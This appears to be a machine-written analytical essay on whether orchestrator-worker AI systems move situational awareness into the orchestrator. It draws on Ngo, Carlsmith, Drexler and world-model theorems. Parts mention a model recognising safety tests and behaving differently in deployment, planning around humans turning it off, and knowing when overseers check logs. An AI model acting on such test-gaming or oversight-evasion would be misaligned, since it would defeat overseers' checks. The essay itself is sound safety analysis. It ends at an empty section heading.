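# Whether dividing AI work among uninformed components moves situational awareness into the orchestrator

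## Orchestrators, workers and the claim that knowledge moves upward

In an orchestrator-worker AI system, one component, the orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the pieces to other components, called workers, and combines their results. Many papers call the workers subagents. Workers are usually large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, and software can give them tools such as web search or a command line. The orchestrator is usually a language model too, though it can be a program or a person. Developers use these systems for tasks too large for one model to process at once, such as surveying a market or checking every file of a large program for one kind of security flaw.

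The arrangement matters for AI safety because some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers depends on knowledge the workers may lack. A worker with a single file to check may not know who wants the check, what will happen to the result, or whether the program is in use anywhere. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that recognises a safety test, behaves well during it, and behaves differently once people rely on the model. A component that cannot tell a test from real use cannot follow that policy, so dividing work among uninformed components seems to offer some protection. The objection is that the knowledge still exists, because something has to keep track of what the pieces are for, and the obvious candidate is the orchestrator.

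### From request to answer

The Research feature of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is one example. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how it works. When a user submits a query, the orchestrator plans an approach and saves the plan to an external memory. Otherwise the plan could be lost, because the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, loses material once it passes 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The orchestrator then creates workers, typically three to five at once, and gives each a research task. Each worker searches on its own, evaluates what it finds and sends its findings back. The orchestrator combines the findings and either creates more workers or stops. Once it stops, a separate citation agent matches claims to sources, and the user receives the answer.

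Other systems vary the details but keep the loop. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) describes it in general terms. The orchestrator sets an intermediate objective, breaks it into subtasks, and gives each one to a worker chosen from a list of profiles showing capabilities, cost and tools. A subtask starts when the ones it depends on have finished. The orchestrator then integrates the results and either starts another round or gives a final answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds two duties, handling exceptions and tracking overall progress. It also notes that the workers generally cannot see the full task.

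The brief is everything the orchestrator passes to a worker: the instruction, selected context, tools and success criteria. *AOrchestra* (2026) formalises a similar idea by representing a worker as a tuple $(I, C, T, M)$, where $I$ is the instruction together with the success criteria, $C$ the selected context, $T$ the set of tools and $M$ the underlying model. The orchestrator fills in the tuple when it creates the worker, and its own only tools are Delegate and Finish. The workers' results depend heavily on how well the orchestrator writes the instruction. Anthropic's early orchestrators sent out one-line briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and once a worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The workers could not coordinate among themselves, so none could correct the overlap.

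The harness is the ordinary program code that runs the models, passes messages between them and limits their tools. By default, the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does not divide the work. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that the model has to plan and execute in the same context window. When the model does delegate, the harness determines much of what a worker can see. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary worker starts with its own standing instructions, the text of the brief, the definitions of its tools and, unless the developer switches this off, the project's file of general instructions. It does not get the orchestrator's standing instructions, conversation with the user or earlier tool results. The orchestrator receives only the worker's final message, not the steps that led to it.

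A worker's ignorance therefore depends on how it is configured, and it is often partial. The project file may well reveal what the software does and for whom. Some workers have a messaging tool and begin with a list of the other named agents in the session. Anthropic also offers a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of everything in the orchestrator's context at that moment, including the whole conversation so far. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a much stricter design, in which workers never communicate with one another. They write their results to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads, and the orchestrator does all the global reasoning and decision-making. This design is a very clear example of the arrangement that the objection is about.

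None of these developers gives secrecy as a reason for dividing the work. *SemaClaw* (2026) emphasizes saving context. The orchestrator keeps a high-level view while each worker carries the detail of its own subtask, so the orchestrator's context does not grow in proportion to the complexity of the whole task. Anthropic wanted capacity. It reported that Claude Opus 4 with a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as ordinary chats. These are the company's own figures for its 2025 models, but they show that the division was meant to improve performance. Anyone who wanted uninformed workers as a safeguard would have to take much more care over what the briefs and project files reveal.

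### Situational awareness and four kinds of fact

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, though some definitions are more demanding than others. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat it as the skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and the context in which it is running, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. They think behavioural tests can measure this skill, and they distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

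Berglund and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model must know in technical detail how people develop models like it, be able to recognise whether it is currently in training, testing or deployment, and hold all this as knowledge about itself. They illustrate the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a worker could learn a lot in training about how companies test language models but never connect any of it with the text it is given.

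The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a looser definition, a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its deployment context, and concludes that leading models are starting to show instances of this reliably in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence conflicted, because a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because the second is about whether real self-knowledge lies behind the behaviour, and it covers studies from 2024 and 2025. The looser definition is mostly enough for a divided system, since a component that behaves differently under test causes much the same trouble whether it inferred the test or remembered it.

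All these definitions include both facts that an orchestrator may need and facts that it could perhaps do without. The four kinds below separate them. This division is meant for the question of orchestration and is not a standard taxonomy, and the borders between the kinds are not always sharp. In the examples, a company has asked an orchestrator-worker system to move its customer records to a new database.

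| Kind of fact | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose facts | What the overall task is, who wants it and why | The company must close its old data centre by the end of the month |
| Deployment facts | Where the system runs, what it can affect, and whether the setting is real or a test | The commands act on the live database and not on a copy |
| Overseer facts | Who may approve, correct or stop the system, and how they check its work | An engineer must approve every deletion and reads the logs each morning |
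| Self facts | What kind of model the system is, how it came by its training, and that people can change or replace it | The orchestrator is a language model, and a newer version will take its place next week |

Three of the kinds resemble items in Ngo and colleagues' list of what a highly aware model would know. The list includes how the model's human supervisors will respond to its behaviour (an overseer fact), that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware (a self fact), and the interface through which it acts on the world (a deployment fact). Purpose facts are mostly missing from the list, although knowing which behaviour the supervisors are looking for is close to one. A list for a single model hardly needs a separate heading for purpose, because a single model normally receives its whole task. In a divided system, knowledge of the task's purpose is among the first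 things a worker loses.

### Strategic awareness

Strategic awareness is a narrower idea than situational awareness, though the names are similar. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it for systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Such a system is strategically aware if the models of the world it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Power here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware planner could answer these about as well as a person can, and would plan with the same models.

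Strategic awareness differs from situational awareness because it concerns power in particular and requires the system to use its knowledge in planning. Most situational facts are mundane, such as which database is live. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model with a sophisticated picture of the world also lacks it if it doesn't use that picture to plan. In the database example, an orchestrator that knows an engineer can halt the run has an overseer fact. It would have strategic awareness if it could also work out what would follow from preventing the halt, or from keeping its passwords after the job, and used such calculations in its planning. Carlsmith adds that several modules could have strategic awareness in combination even if none has it alone.

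*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) also uses the term "strategic awareness", but for the fourth of five levels of situational awareness, at which a system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. That definition does not mention power over people. Only Carlsmith's sense matters for the argument about orchestrators.

### The relocation claim

Informally, an agent has goals, implementation capacity (the means to act), situational awareness (here in the broad sense of an understanding of the world that is relevant to its goals) and planning capacity (the ability to use that understanding to choose actions that serve the goals). A person has all four, but they can also be divided among separate components. For example, a client who can't measure a plot of land can hire a surveyor, who can do it competently without knowing why the client wants the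 figures. In an orchestrator-worker system, the user supplies the goal, the workers and their tools have most of the implementation capacity, and the orchestrator does most of the planning. The remaining question is which components have the situational awareness.

The relocation claim places it with the planner. It holds that situational awareness withheld from the workers must reappear in the orchestrator if the system is to be useful. The argument for it has four premises, each of which could fail in its own way:

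1. Useful open-ended work depends on situational facts. (This fails if the work does not need the facts.)
2. If the workers lack those facts, something else in the system must hold them while it runs. (This fails if the designers used the facts up beforehand, when they laid down the steps.)
3. That something is the orchestrator. (This fails if several components each hold a part and none holds the whole.)
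4. The orchestrator is an AI model. (This fails if a person or an ordinary program does the orchestrating.)

The word "open-ended" matters because a designer can build situational facts into a system only for the steps they can foresee. A designer who knows that the database is live can put a backup before every deletion, and then nothing in the running system has to represent that fact. Anthropic says it lets a model direct research because the steps are difficult to foresee. The dependence on situational facts is also contested. Richard Ngo, Carlsmith and Eric Drexler, a researcher who favours building AI as a collection of separate services, disagree about how much broad understanding capable systems need. Anthropic already sells one version of a system with a program in the orchestrator's place. Its *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a script that decides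 which worker runs next and stores the intermediate results, though the model usually writes the script and so needs the relevant facts when writing it.

The premises may also hold for one kind of fact and fail for another. An orchestrator that has to rearrange the database move when a step fails can hardly do it well without knowing the deadline, which is a purpose fact. It would not need to know which engineer approves deletions, because the harness could block every deletion until the approval arrives. Knowing that a newer model will soon replace the orchestrator seems even less useful for the move. If that pattern is general, the claim is strongest for purpose facts and weakest for self facts. The test-gaming that Berglund and colleagues describe relies much less on purpose facts than on deployment, overseer and self facts. However, a capable model might infer many of those facts from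 a full account of the task, so telling it the purpose would also give it some of them.

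## Whether coordination requires understanding the whole task

In the database example, the orchestrator needed to know the deadline but not who approves deletions. Whether coordination in general follows that pattern depends on how much a coordinating component has to understand. The best-known arguments about this predate most orchestrators made from language models. They start from *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Drexler (2019) argued that AI development naturally leads to large collections of services and doesn't have to lead to a single general agent. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or simulating a design. The collection as a whole can do very broad tasks because some services coordinate others.

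### Ngo's overseer service

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that such services would replace people at most difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he argued that coordinating them well on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. Even if there are plenty of bounded modules that are each good at their job, a task that nobody designed them for requires something to work out which modules to use and how to combine them. Ngo called the component that would do this an "overseer service", meaning an orchestrator rather than a person who approves or stops a system.

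Besides world knowledge, Ngo thought this component would need superhuman planning ability and probably arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a system before it starts afresh. A translation service can finish an episode with every sentence, which keeps it focused on the current sentence. A component that must carry out a complex plan and monitor the results needs longer episodes, so it is much less clear that training would keep it short-sighted. Ngo worried that if some combination of modules can do most complex tasks, a component that chooses the combinations can get most things done, including those that serve its own goals.

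A broad understanding of the world most obviously includes two of the four kinds of fact, purpose facts and deployment facts. An orchestrator can hardly choose modules for moving a company's records without knowing something about what the company wants from the move and what breaks if the database goes offline. The long episodes also involve a few overseer facts, because a three-week job will probably face a refused approval or a change of instructions, and a plan that doesn't allow for either will sometimes fail.

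To allocate work, the orchestrator has to know what the modules can do, but it doesn't necessarily have to know about itself. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its workers could learn something about itself from their typical mistakes. Even so, it can pick the right worker for a file check without knowing how it was trained.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer service itself consists of bounded services. In that case, he wrote, the real disagreement is about whether a coordinator assembled from bounded parts could compete with a unified one. He doubted it, because many complex tasks don't separate cleanly. To write his post, for example, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and that impression changed as he wrote and drew on a wide range of his background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand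 the ideas while another wrote the post.

He did not object to modules themselves, but he thought that requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules fit together would be very uncompetitive, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already beating hand-designed ones on fairly simple tasks. He also expected services that need similar abilities to merge, because one system that learns new tasks quickly is more efficient than many that each need retraining.

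Current products partly support both Drexler and Ngo. Claude's Research feature delegates work through plain English briefs that people can read, and the divided system beat a single model on Anthropic's own test. That fits Drexler's picture better than Ngo's. But, roughly as Ngo expected, the component that writes the briefs is a general-purpose language model with very broad knowledge of the world rather than an assembly of bounded services. The claim that situational awareness moves into the orchestrator depends on this second point. If developers built a coordinator from bounded services, Ngo's argument implies that the facts about purpose and deployment would be somewhere in the coordinating layer, but no single component would have to hold all of them.

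### Carlsmith's modular chief executive

Carlsmith gave three reasons why people might build systems that plan with strategic awareness. Such systems may be useful. They may also be the easiest to build with the available techniques, since training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. Finally, the awareness may arise as a by-product, for example when a system unexpectedly infers a strategically important fact. He put the most weight on usefulness, and wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that these systems weren't uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done.

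He argues that strategic awareness is useful because it seems closely related to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and recognise the available routes to an objective. People who want AI for business, military or political strategy will want systems with this capacity. The argument is a reason to expect an orchestrator to need deployment facts and some knowledge of the people it deals with, who may include its overseers. It is a reason to expect a need for self facts only where the system's own position affects the objective, and a business strategy, for example, rarely depends on how the model was trained.

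Carlsmith also warned against trusting arguments of this type too far. People have often claimed that an AI system will need some capability for a task because humans use it, and he thought such claims had a quite poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little big-picture understanding, though one might have expected driving to require a lot of it. It was also unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft did any high-level planning. The relocation claim is open to the same doubt, since it infers from how human managers work that an orchestrator must know what they know. The doubt is weaker for open-ended work. Driving and StarCraft are single tasks that a system can practice many times, but Carlsmith thought that most useful tasks might lack large amounts of training data, and that general learners with a broad picture of the world might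 be the best way to automate those.

Carlsmith's most useful contribution to the question is a toy example in which a company wants to automate the long-term planning that its chief executive does. He suggested that the best way might be a set of four interacting systems, none of which is a strategically aware planner. The last column below sorts what each system would need to know by kind of fact, which Carlsmith did not do.

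| System | What it does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings predictor | Predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings | Deployment facts on a very large scale: markets, competitors, what the company can do |
| Plan generator | Generates plans that the predictor rates highly | A purpose fact, reduced to a score that it should raise |
| Approval predictor | Predicts whether a panel of human judges would deem a plan legal and ethical | Something close to an overseer fact: what the judges would accept |
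| Plan divider | Breaks a plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems | The plan, and what the other systems can do |

Together, the four components try to raise earnings in a way the judges would accept, though none of them has to be trying to do so on its own. Carlsmith counts the combination as a strategically aware planner, and he stresses that the designers built the components to perform that function together.

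The plan divider does most of an orchestrator's job, yet it is among the least informed of the four components. It needs the plan but not the company's reasons for wanting it. The example therefore directly challenges the premise that the missing facts end up in the orchestrator. The system still requires broad understanding, because the earnings predictor has to account for how a plan affects earnings through customers, rivals, courts and the company's own staff. But the component with the broadest knowledge only makes predictions and doesn't choose or assign anything. It is unclear whether real components would work this well separately, since nobody built the system, and a plan that fails halfway would have to go back to the generator with an account of what went wrong.

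### How much a manager shares with the specialists

One of Drexler's two replies to the view that broad understanding is needed draws on how organisations work. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so people can learn them separately and practise them in parallel. A company that develops and runs a chemical plant needs someone to manage across these fields, but Drexler says this management has "only limited overlap" with the information and knowledge that the specialists use. The manager might need to know when the reactor will be ready and what a delay would cost, but not how the reaction works.

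That is a good argument against an orchestrator that knows everything its workers know, but a much weaker one against the relocation claim, part of which it arguably supports. A manager whose knowledge overlaps little with the specialists' may still know a great deal. A plant manager knows things a chemist may not, such as who ordered the product, when they need it and how much money is left. These are mostly facts about purpose and deployment, the same facts that a designer withholds from uninformed workers.

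Drexler's other reply compares divided systems with a single general agent. He sketched an architecture for engineering design in which a conversational interface turns people's requests into informal descriptions, a second level turns those into formal specifications, and a core process generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. A shared library stores earlier results. He wrote that human engineers organise design in the same general way, and that a single general agent would have to do all of these tasks too, just out of sight: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." On this view, needing a coordinator with broad knowledge is not a fair objection to a divided system, because a unified system needs the same knowledge and makes it harder to see.

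The design architecture also shows how a system could stop purpose facts from spreading. The interface has to understand what the customer wants the bridge or the chip for. The earlier levels then turn the request into a specification, and the core process can work from that alone if it includes the general constraints that customers leave unsaid. The purpose facts stay at the top, near where an orchestrator would be. No component's task includes improving its own structure, so none obviously needs self facts.

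Some of Drexler's examples involve much less understanding. In one machine translation system from 2017, a managerial component sends each sentence fragment to several small expert networks selected from a pool of thousands. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning their specialities, and the managerial component coordinates them without understanding what the document is for. Drexler also suggested that a system could match tasks to services by representing both as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and looking up the service nearest to the task. He pointed out that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used such lookups to recommend products among billions of items and customers.

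Both examples show that assigning pieces can be almost mechanical, but they cover only part of an orchestrator's job because the pieces already exist. The translation system always receives sentences, and it was trained with feedback on an enormous number of them. With an open-ended request, something first has to decide what the pieces are.

Drexler and Ngo disagree less about knowledge than their dispute suggests. Drexler argues that a system can be limited to one task without limiting what it knows about the world, and that extensive world knowledge can help with tasks such as translation. He expects safety to come more from bounding tasks and leaving strategic decisions to people than from keeping systems ignorant. His view therefore gives little support to the hope that using uninformed workers will leave a system with no well-informed component.

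### The good regulator theorem

The arguments so far rest on plausibility. Several mathematical results seem to offer firmer grounds, and the oldest is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anything that successfully steers a large project would have to contain a model of that project.

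The set-up has three variables. A system is in some state $S$, a regulator sees the state and takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an output $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In a heated room, $S$ could be the weather, $R$ the setting of the heater and $Z$ the temperature indoors. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the output predictable, which in mathematical terms means minimising the entropy

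$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log P(z).$$

Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one output and sometimes an action that leads to another. Always choosing the output that is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the best regulators never mix outputs within a state. They might still alternate between actions that lead to the same output, but this adds complexity without lowering the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action in each state. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model of the system.

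This is a very weak sense of "model". A list that pairs cold weather with "on" and warm weather with "off" would qualify, though it contains nothing about how heat moves or what tomorrow will be like. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping can even be constant. If shutting a valve gives the same output whatever the state of the system, the best regulator always shuts the valve, and its "model" doesn't distinguish between states. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the definition is far too permissive, since it applies to systems that use no internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, write that researchers in artificial life, who simulate or build lifelike systems, have produced many systems that perform tasks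 with no apparent model. This suggests that the 1970 result doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted set-up.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, tried to repair the theorem. He thought the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper, but that a better theorem was available. His regulator aims for a high expected score instead of a predictable output, and it sees only some data $X$ about the system, not the true state $S$. The important change is that the regulator must store a summary $M$ of $X$ before it learns $Y$, which determines which game it is playing. It then has to choose its action using only $M$ and $Y$. If the possible games are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the states would change the best action in at least one game, then $M$ has to preserve the whole distribution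 $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the data.

This is a much more substantial kind of model, and it distinguishes workers from orchestrators. A worker usually reads its brief before its data, so if the brief names one kind of security flaw, the worker can ignore everything else in the file. An orchestrator reads the workers' results before it knows all the decisions they will have to support, so it has a reason to keep a fuller picture. That picture still only has to include $S$, the part of the world that the games are about. If none of the decisions depends on who built the orchestrator, its model $M$ can leave that out.

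### World models and goal depth

Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding result about models that predict what each action will do. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities don't change over time, the agent sees which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ close to the true probabilities.

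The agent receives goals, which can consist of several sub-goals it must reach in order. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. In the database example, the goal of copying the records, checking the copy, switching the customers over and deleting the old records would have a depth of four. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, which takes a sequence of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

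The only assumption about the agent is that it is competent. It doesn't have to be perfect or reason in any particular way. Competent means that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have. This is the regret bound, and $\delta$ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

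The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices. When the maintenance robot goes to look for an engineer, its choice shows that the repair was the less promising option. The general method is to pick a state, an action and a possible outcome, and give the agent the goal of trying that action $n$ times in that state. The agent can succeed in one of two ways, with the outcome occurring either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Each way requires a different first move, so the first move shows which one the agent has chosen. Repeating this for every $r$ from 0 to $n$ shows the value at which the agent switches from one way to the other.

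Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.3 and there are ten trials. The chance of at most two occurrences is about 38%, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is about 65%, so at $r = 3$ it switches. Anyone watching can conclude that the probability is about three in ten, although the agent never stated it. With an imperfect agent the switching point is less exact, and the error in the estimate satisfies

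$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The depth $n$ is in the denominator of the maximum error, so competence at deeper goals implies a more accurate model. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error is 0.79 at depth 2, which hardly constrains the model. It falls to 0.25 at depth 11 and about 0.08 at depth 101. If the goals are deep enough, even an agent that often fails at them must have learned a lot about its environment, as long as its failure rate is below 1.

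Richens and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. These environments are tiny compared with a company's computer systems, but the experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on flawless agents.

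Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent is optimal for every goal it has to achieve with its next move, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, not even a rough range. Such an agent can pick the right action without knowing how likely the action is to work or what would follow from it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original theorem's assumptions. The result still holds for agents that don't see the true state, and for agents that choose partly at random if their failure rate is below one half. He also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required, since goals with only two alternatives are enough when the agent isn't random.

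### Which component the theorem applies to

A worker resembles the one-step agent. If it is asked to check one file for one flaw, its job ends with the answer, and it can do that job well without being able to predict what will happen to the program afterwards. An orchestrator that has to complete a whole migration is more like an agent whose goal takes many steps. It chooses each step based on what that step makes possible later, and an error in its understanding of the project can ruin several later steps.

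The resemblance is only partial, because depth depends on the task, not on the component's place in the system. A worker that spends an hour fixing a broken program pursues many sub-goals, so by the same reasoning it must learn how that program behaves. It would model a small part of the world well and perhaps the rest not at all. An orchestrator that sends the same three briefs for every request may need no more of a model than a shallow worker does.

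The theorem also does not specify how finely the states have to divide the world. An orchestrator whose only actions are to delegate and to finish, like the one in AOrchestra, has to predict transitions such as "if a worker receives this brief, the records will probably be in the new format afterwards". It can get these right without knowing how the worker converts a record. In this respect the theorem fits Drexler's view of management quite well, since a coarse model of the whole project can be accurate and still overlap very little with the workers' detailed models.

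A more serious gap is that the theorem is about agents, meaning anything that turns goals and observations into actions, and an entire orchestrator-worker system fits that description. If the system succeeds at a wide range of deep goals, its behaviour as a whole must encode a world model, but the theorem doesn't place that model in any one component. Carlsmith's four-part chief executive could satisfy the theorem without any of the parts doing so. So could a very elaborate program whose designers had built the right response to every situation into the code. The theorem is therefore good support for the premise that useful open-ended work depends on facts about the situation, but not for the further premises that the facts are in the orchestrator and that the orchestrator is an AI model. Applying it to the orchestrator alone requires showing that the orchestrator itself makes the choices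 on which the deep goals depend. This is mostly true in Claude's Research feature, where the orchestrator plans the approach and decides when to stop.

An orchestrator also has a restricted view, because it often receives only the workers' final messages. Cifuentes's extension of his theorem to hidden states applies here only if the orchestrator's goals are about the true state of the world. If the goals are about observations, he notes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. So an orchestrator whose job counts as done when every worker reports success could do well by learning only about reports. If the records actually have to be in the new database, it must also learn how the reports relate to the records. Cifuentes adds that his proof assumes no penalty for delay, because its optimal agent moves mostly at random until it reaches the goal. He says a time limit might make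 the result false, and the company in the example has to finish by the end of the month.

Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that this is strictly more knowledge than an agent needs to handle new goals in a fixed environment. An orchestrator that a vendor sells to thousands of customers has a harder job, and more need of facts about its deployment, than one that serves one company and one database.

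### When success depends on overseers or on the system itself

A model can be good enough for these theorems and still leave things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still surprisingly ambiguous, but states clearly that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. What it must capture depends on the goals, and goals depend on some of the four kinds of fact much more often than on others.

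In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent receives the goal as an input, so the theorem assumes the agent has this purpose fact rather than proving that it needs it. The theorem does show that the agent needs knowledge of the means, which corresponds mainly to deployment facts: what the commands affect, which steps can fail and what a failure leads to. This knowledge doesn't include every deployment fact. If a command has the same effects in a test as in real use, an orchestrator can predict them without knowing which of the two it is in.

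An orchestrator needs facts about its overseers when the outcome depends on them. Suppose it can either ask the engineer to approve a quick deletion or use a slower method that needs no approval. As with the maintenance robot, an orchestrator that reliably chooses well must encode how likely the engineer is to agree. But if the harness enforces the approval and there is no other method, the orchestrator only has to allow for a delay.

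The model may not represent rare interventions at all. Suppose an engineer halts the run in one case out of a hundred. With a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 101, the formula permits an error of about 0.016, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a halt. An orchestrator could therefore treat that probability as zero and still satisfy the regret bound. Richens and colleagues note more generally that imperfect agents may not need to learn rare transitions.

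These theorems give even less reason to expect an orchestrator to represent facts about itself. Their states describe the environment and need not include how developers trained the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to environments where developers can delete or permanently replace the system, which could then never return to work. It could apply to a temporary pause that an engineer later lifts, and an orchestrator whose success often depended on such pauses would have to encode them. But it could encode them as it does a network failure, as something that interrupts the work, without representing that it is the thing being paused.

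Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense would also require the agent to plan with its world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose.

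## Splitting the task and briefing the workers

The theorems don't establish which facts an orchestrator uses, which is easier to see in a particular job. In the first half of its work, the orchestrator interprets the request, then decides where to divide the task and what to tell each worker.

### Moving a billing service

Suppose a firm asks an orchestrator-worker system to move its billing service to a new provider by 30 September. Moving the service could mean moving only the customers' current details or also ten years of old invoices, and the deadline could be for sending the first bill from the new provider or for closing the account with the old one. The orchestrator can settle both points if it knows why the date matters. If the old contract ends that day and the firm then loses access to the records held by the old provider, the old invoices have to move too, and the new provider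 must be ready to send October's bills.

The orchestrator then has to decide how to divide the job. It could divide it by customer and give each of four workers a quarter of the customers to move from start to finish. The workers could all start at once, but each would have to decide how to treat a half-paid invoice, and they might decide differently. Alternatively, it could divide the job by type of work. A data worker would convert the records, a code worker would change the software that sends charges to the provider, a checking worker would compare trial invoices with real ones from the old service, and a notice worker would write to the customers. Only the data worker would then decide how to treat half-paid invoices, but the checking worker would have to wait for the data and code workers to finish. Suppose the orchestrator chooses this second option.

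The table sorts twelve facts about the job. A component needs a fact if it would probably do its part worse without it.

| Kind | Fact | Does the orchestrator need it to cut the task? | Which workers need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The old contract and access to the old records end on 30 September | Yes | Notice worker, but only the date |
| Purpose | The firm is changing provider because it will soon sell in euros | Yes | Code and checking workers, but only that the service must handle euros |
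| Purpose | The owners hope that lower fees will attract a buyer for the firm | No | None |
| Deployment | Invoices go out on the first of each month | Yes | None |
| Deployment | Support staff use the same live customer database all day | Yes | Data worker, unless its access is read-only |
| Deployment | The new provider records amounts in cents and the old one in dollars | No | Data, code and checking workers |
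| Deployment | The new provider has a trial mode that charges nobody | Yes | Code and checking workers |
| Deployment | The job is real and not an exercise for observing the system | No | None |
| Overseer | The finance director must approve the switch and usually takes two days | Only the delay | None |
| Overseer | An engineer reads the system's logs every weekday evening | No | None |
| Self | The workers are language models that see only their briefs | Yes | None |
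| Self | The developers will replace the orchestrator's model next month | No | None |

The invoice dates and the approval delay mostly affect the schedule. The switch has to come after the September invoices and before the October ones, so the orchestrator must ask for approval by 28 September, and preferably much earlier in case the answer is no. The workers don't need to know this, because the orchestrator can start them on time.

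Three workers need to know whether amounts are in cents or dollars, but the orchestrator doesn't. If the data worker converts amounts to cents and the code worker assumes dollars, customers could get bills for a hundred times what they owe. The orchestrator can prevent this by giving all three workers the same documentation, which it doesn't have to read. Drexler's manager, whose knowledge overlaps little with the specialists', would work in much the same way.

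Neither the orchestrator nor the workers need to know about the possible buyer, whether the job is an exercise, when the engineer reads the logs, or that a new model is coming. These four facts include one of each kind, so even purpose facts aren't always useful. The orchestrator does need one self fact, that the workers see only their briefs. Otherwise it might tell the code worker to "use the format we agreed" when that worker never saw the agreement. But this fact is about how the system fits together and doesn't include how the model was trained or who can replace it.

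The example is invented, and other facts would give other results. If the finance director tends to refuse changes that affect the largest customers, the orchestrator should know that, because it might move those customers last. A fact matters if it would change how the orchestrator splits the task or briefs the workers, and the type of fact only roughly indicates whether it would.

An orchestrator will probably also have facts that it doesn't need. If the user pastes in a long email discussion, something has to read it to find out that the euros matter and the buyer doesn't. A person or a separate filter could do this first, but then that person or filter would have the irrelevant facts. This arguably supports the relocation claim better than the usefulness of any particular fact does, because a component can't choose what to withhold from the workers without seeing it.

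### What AOrchestra's workers receive

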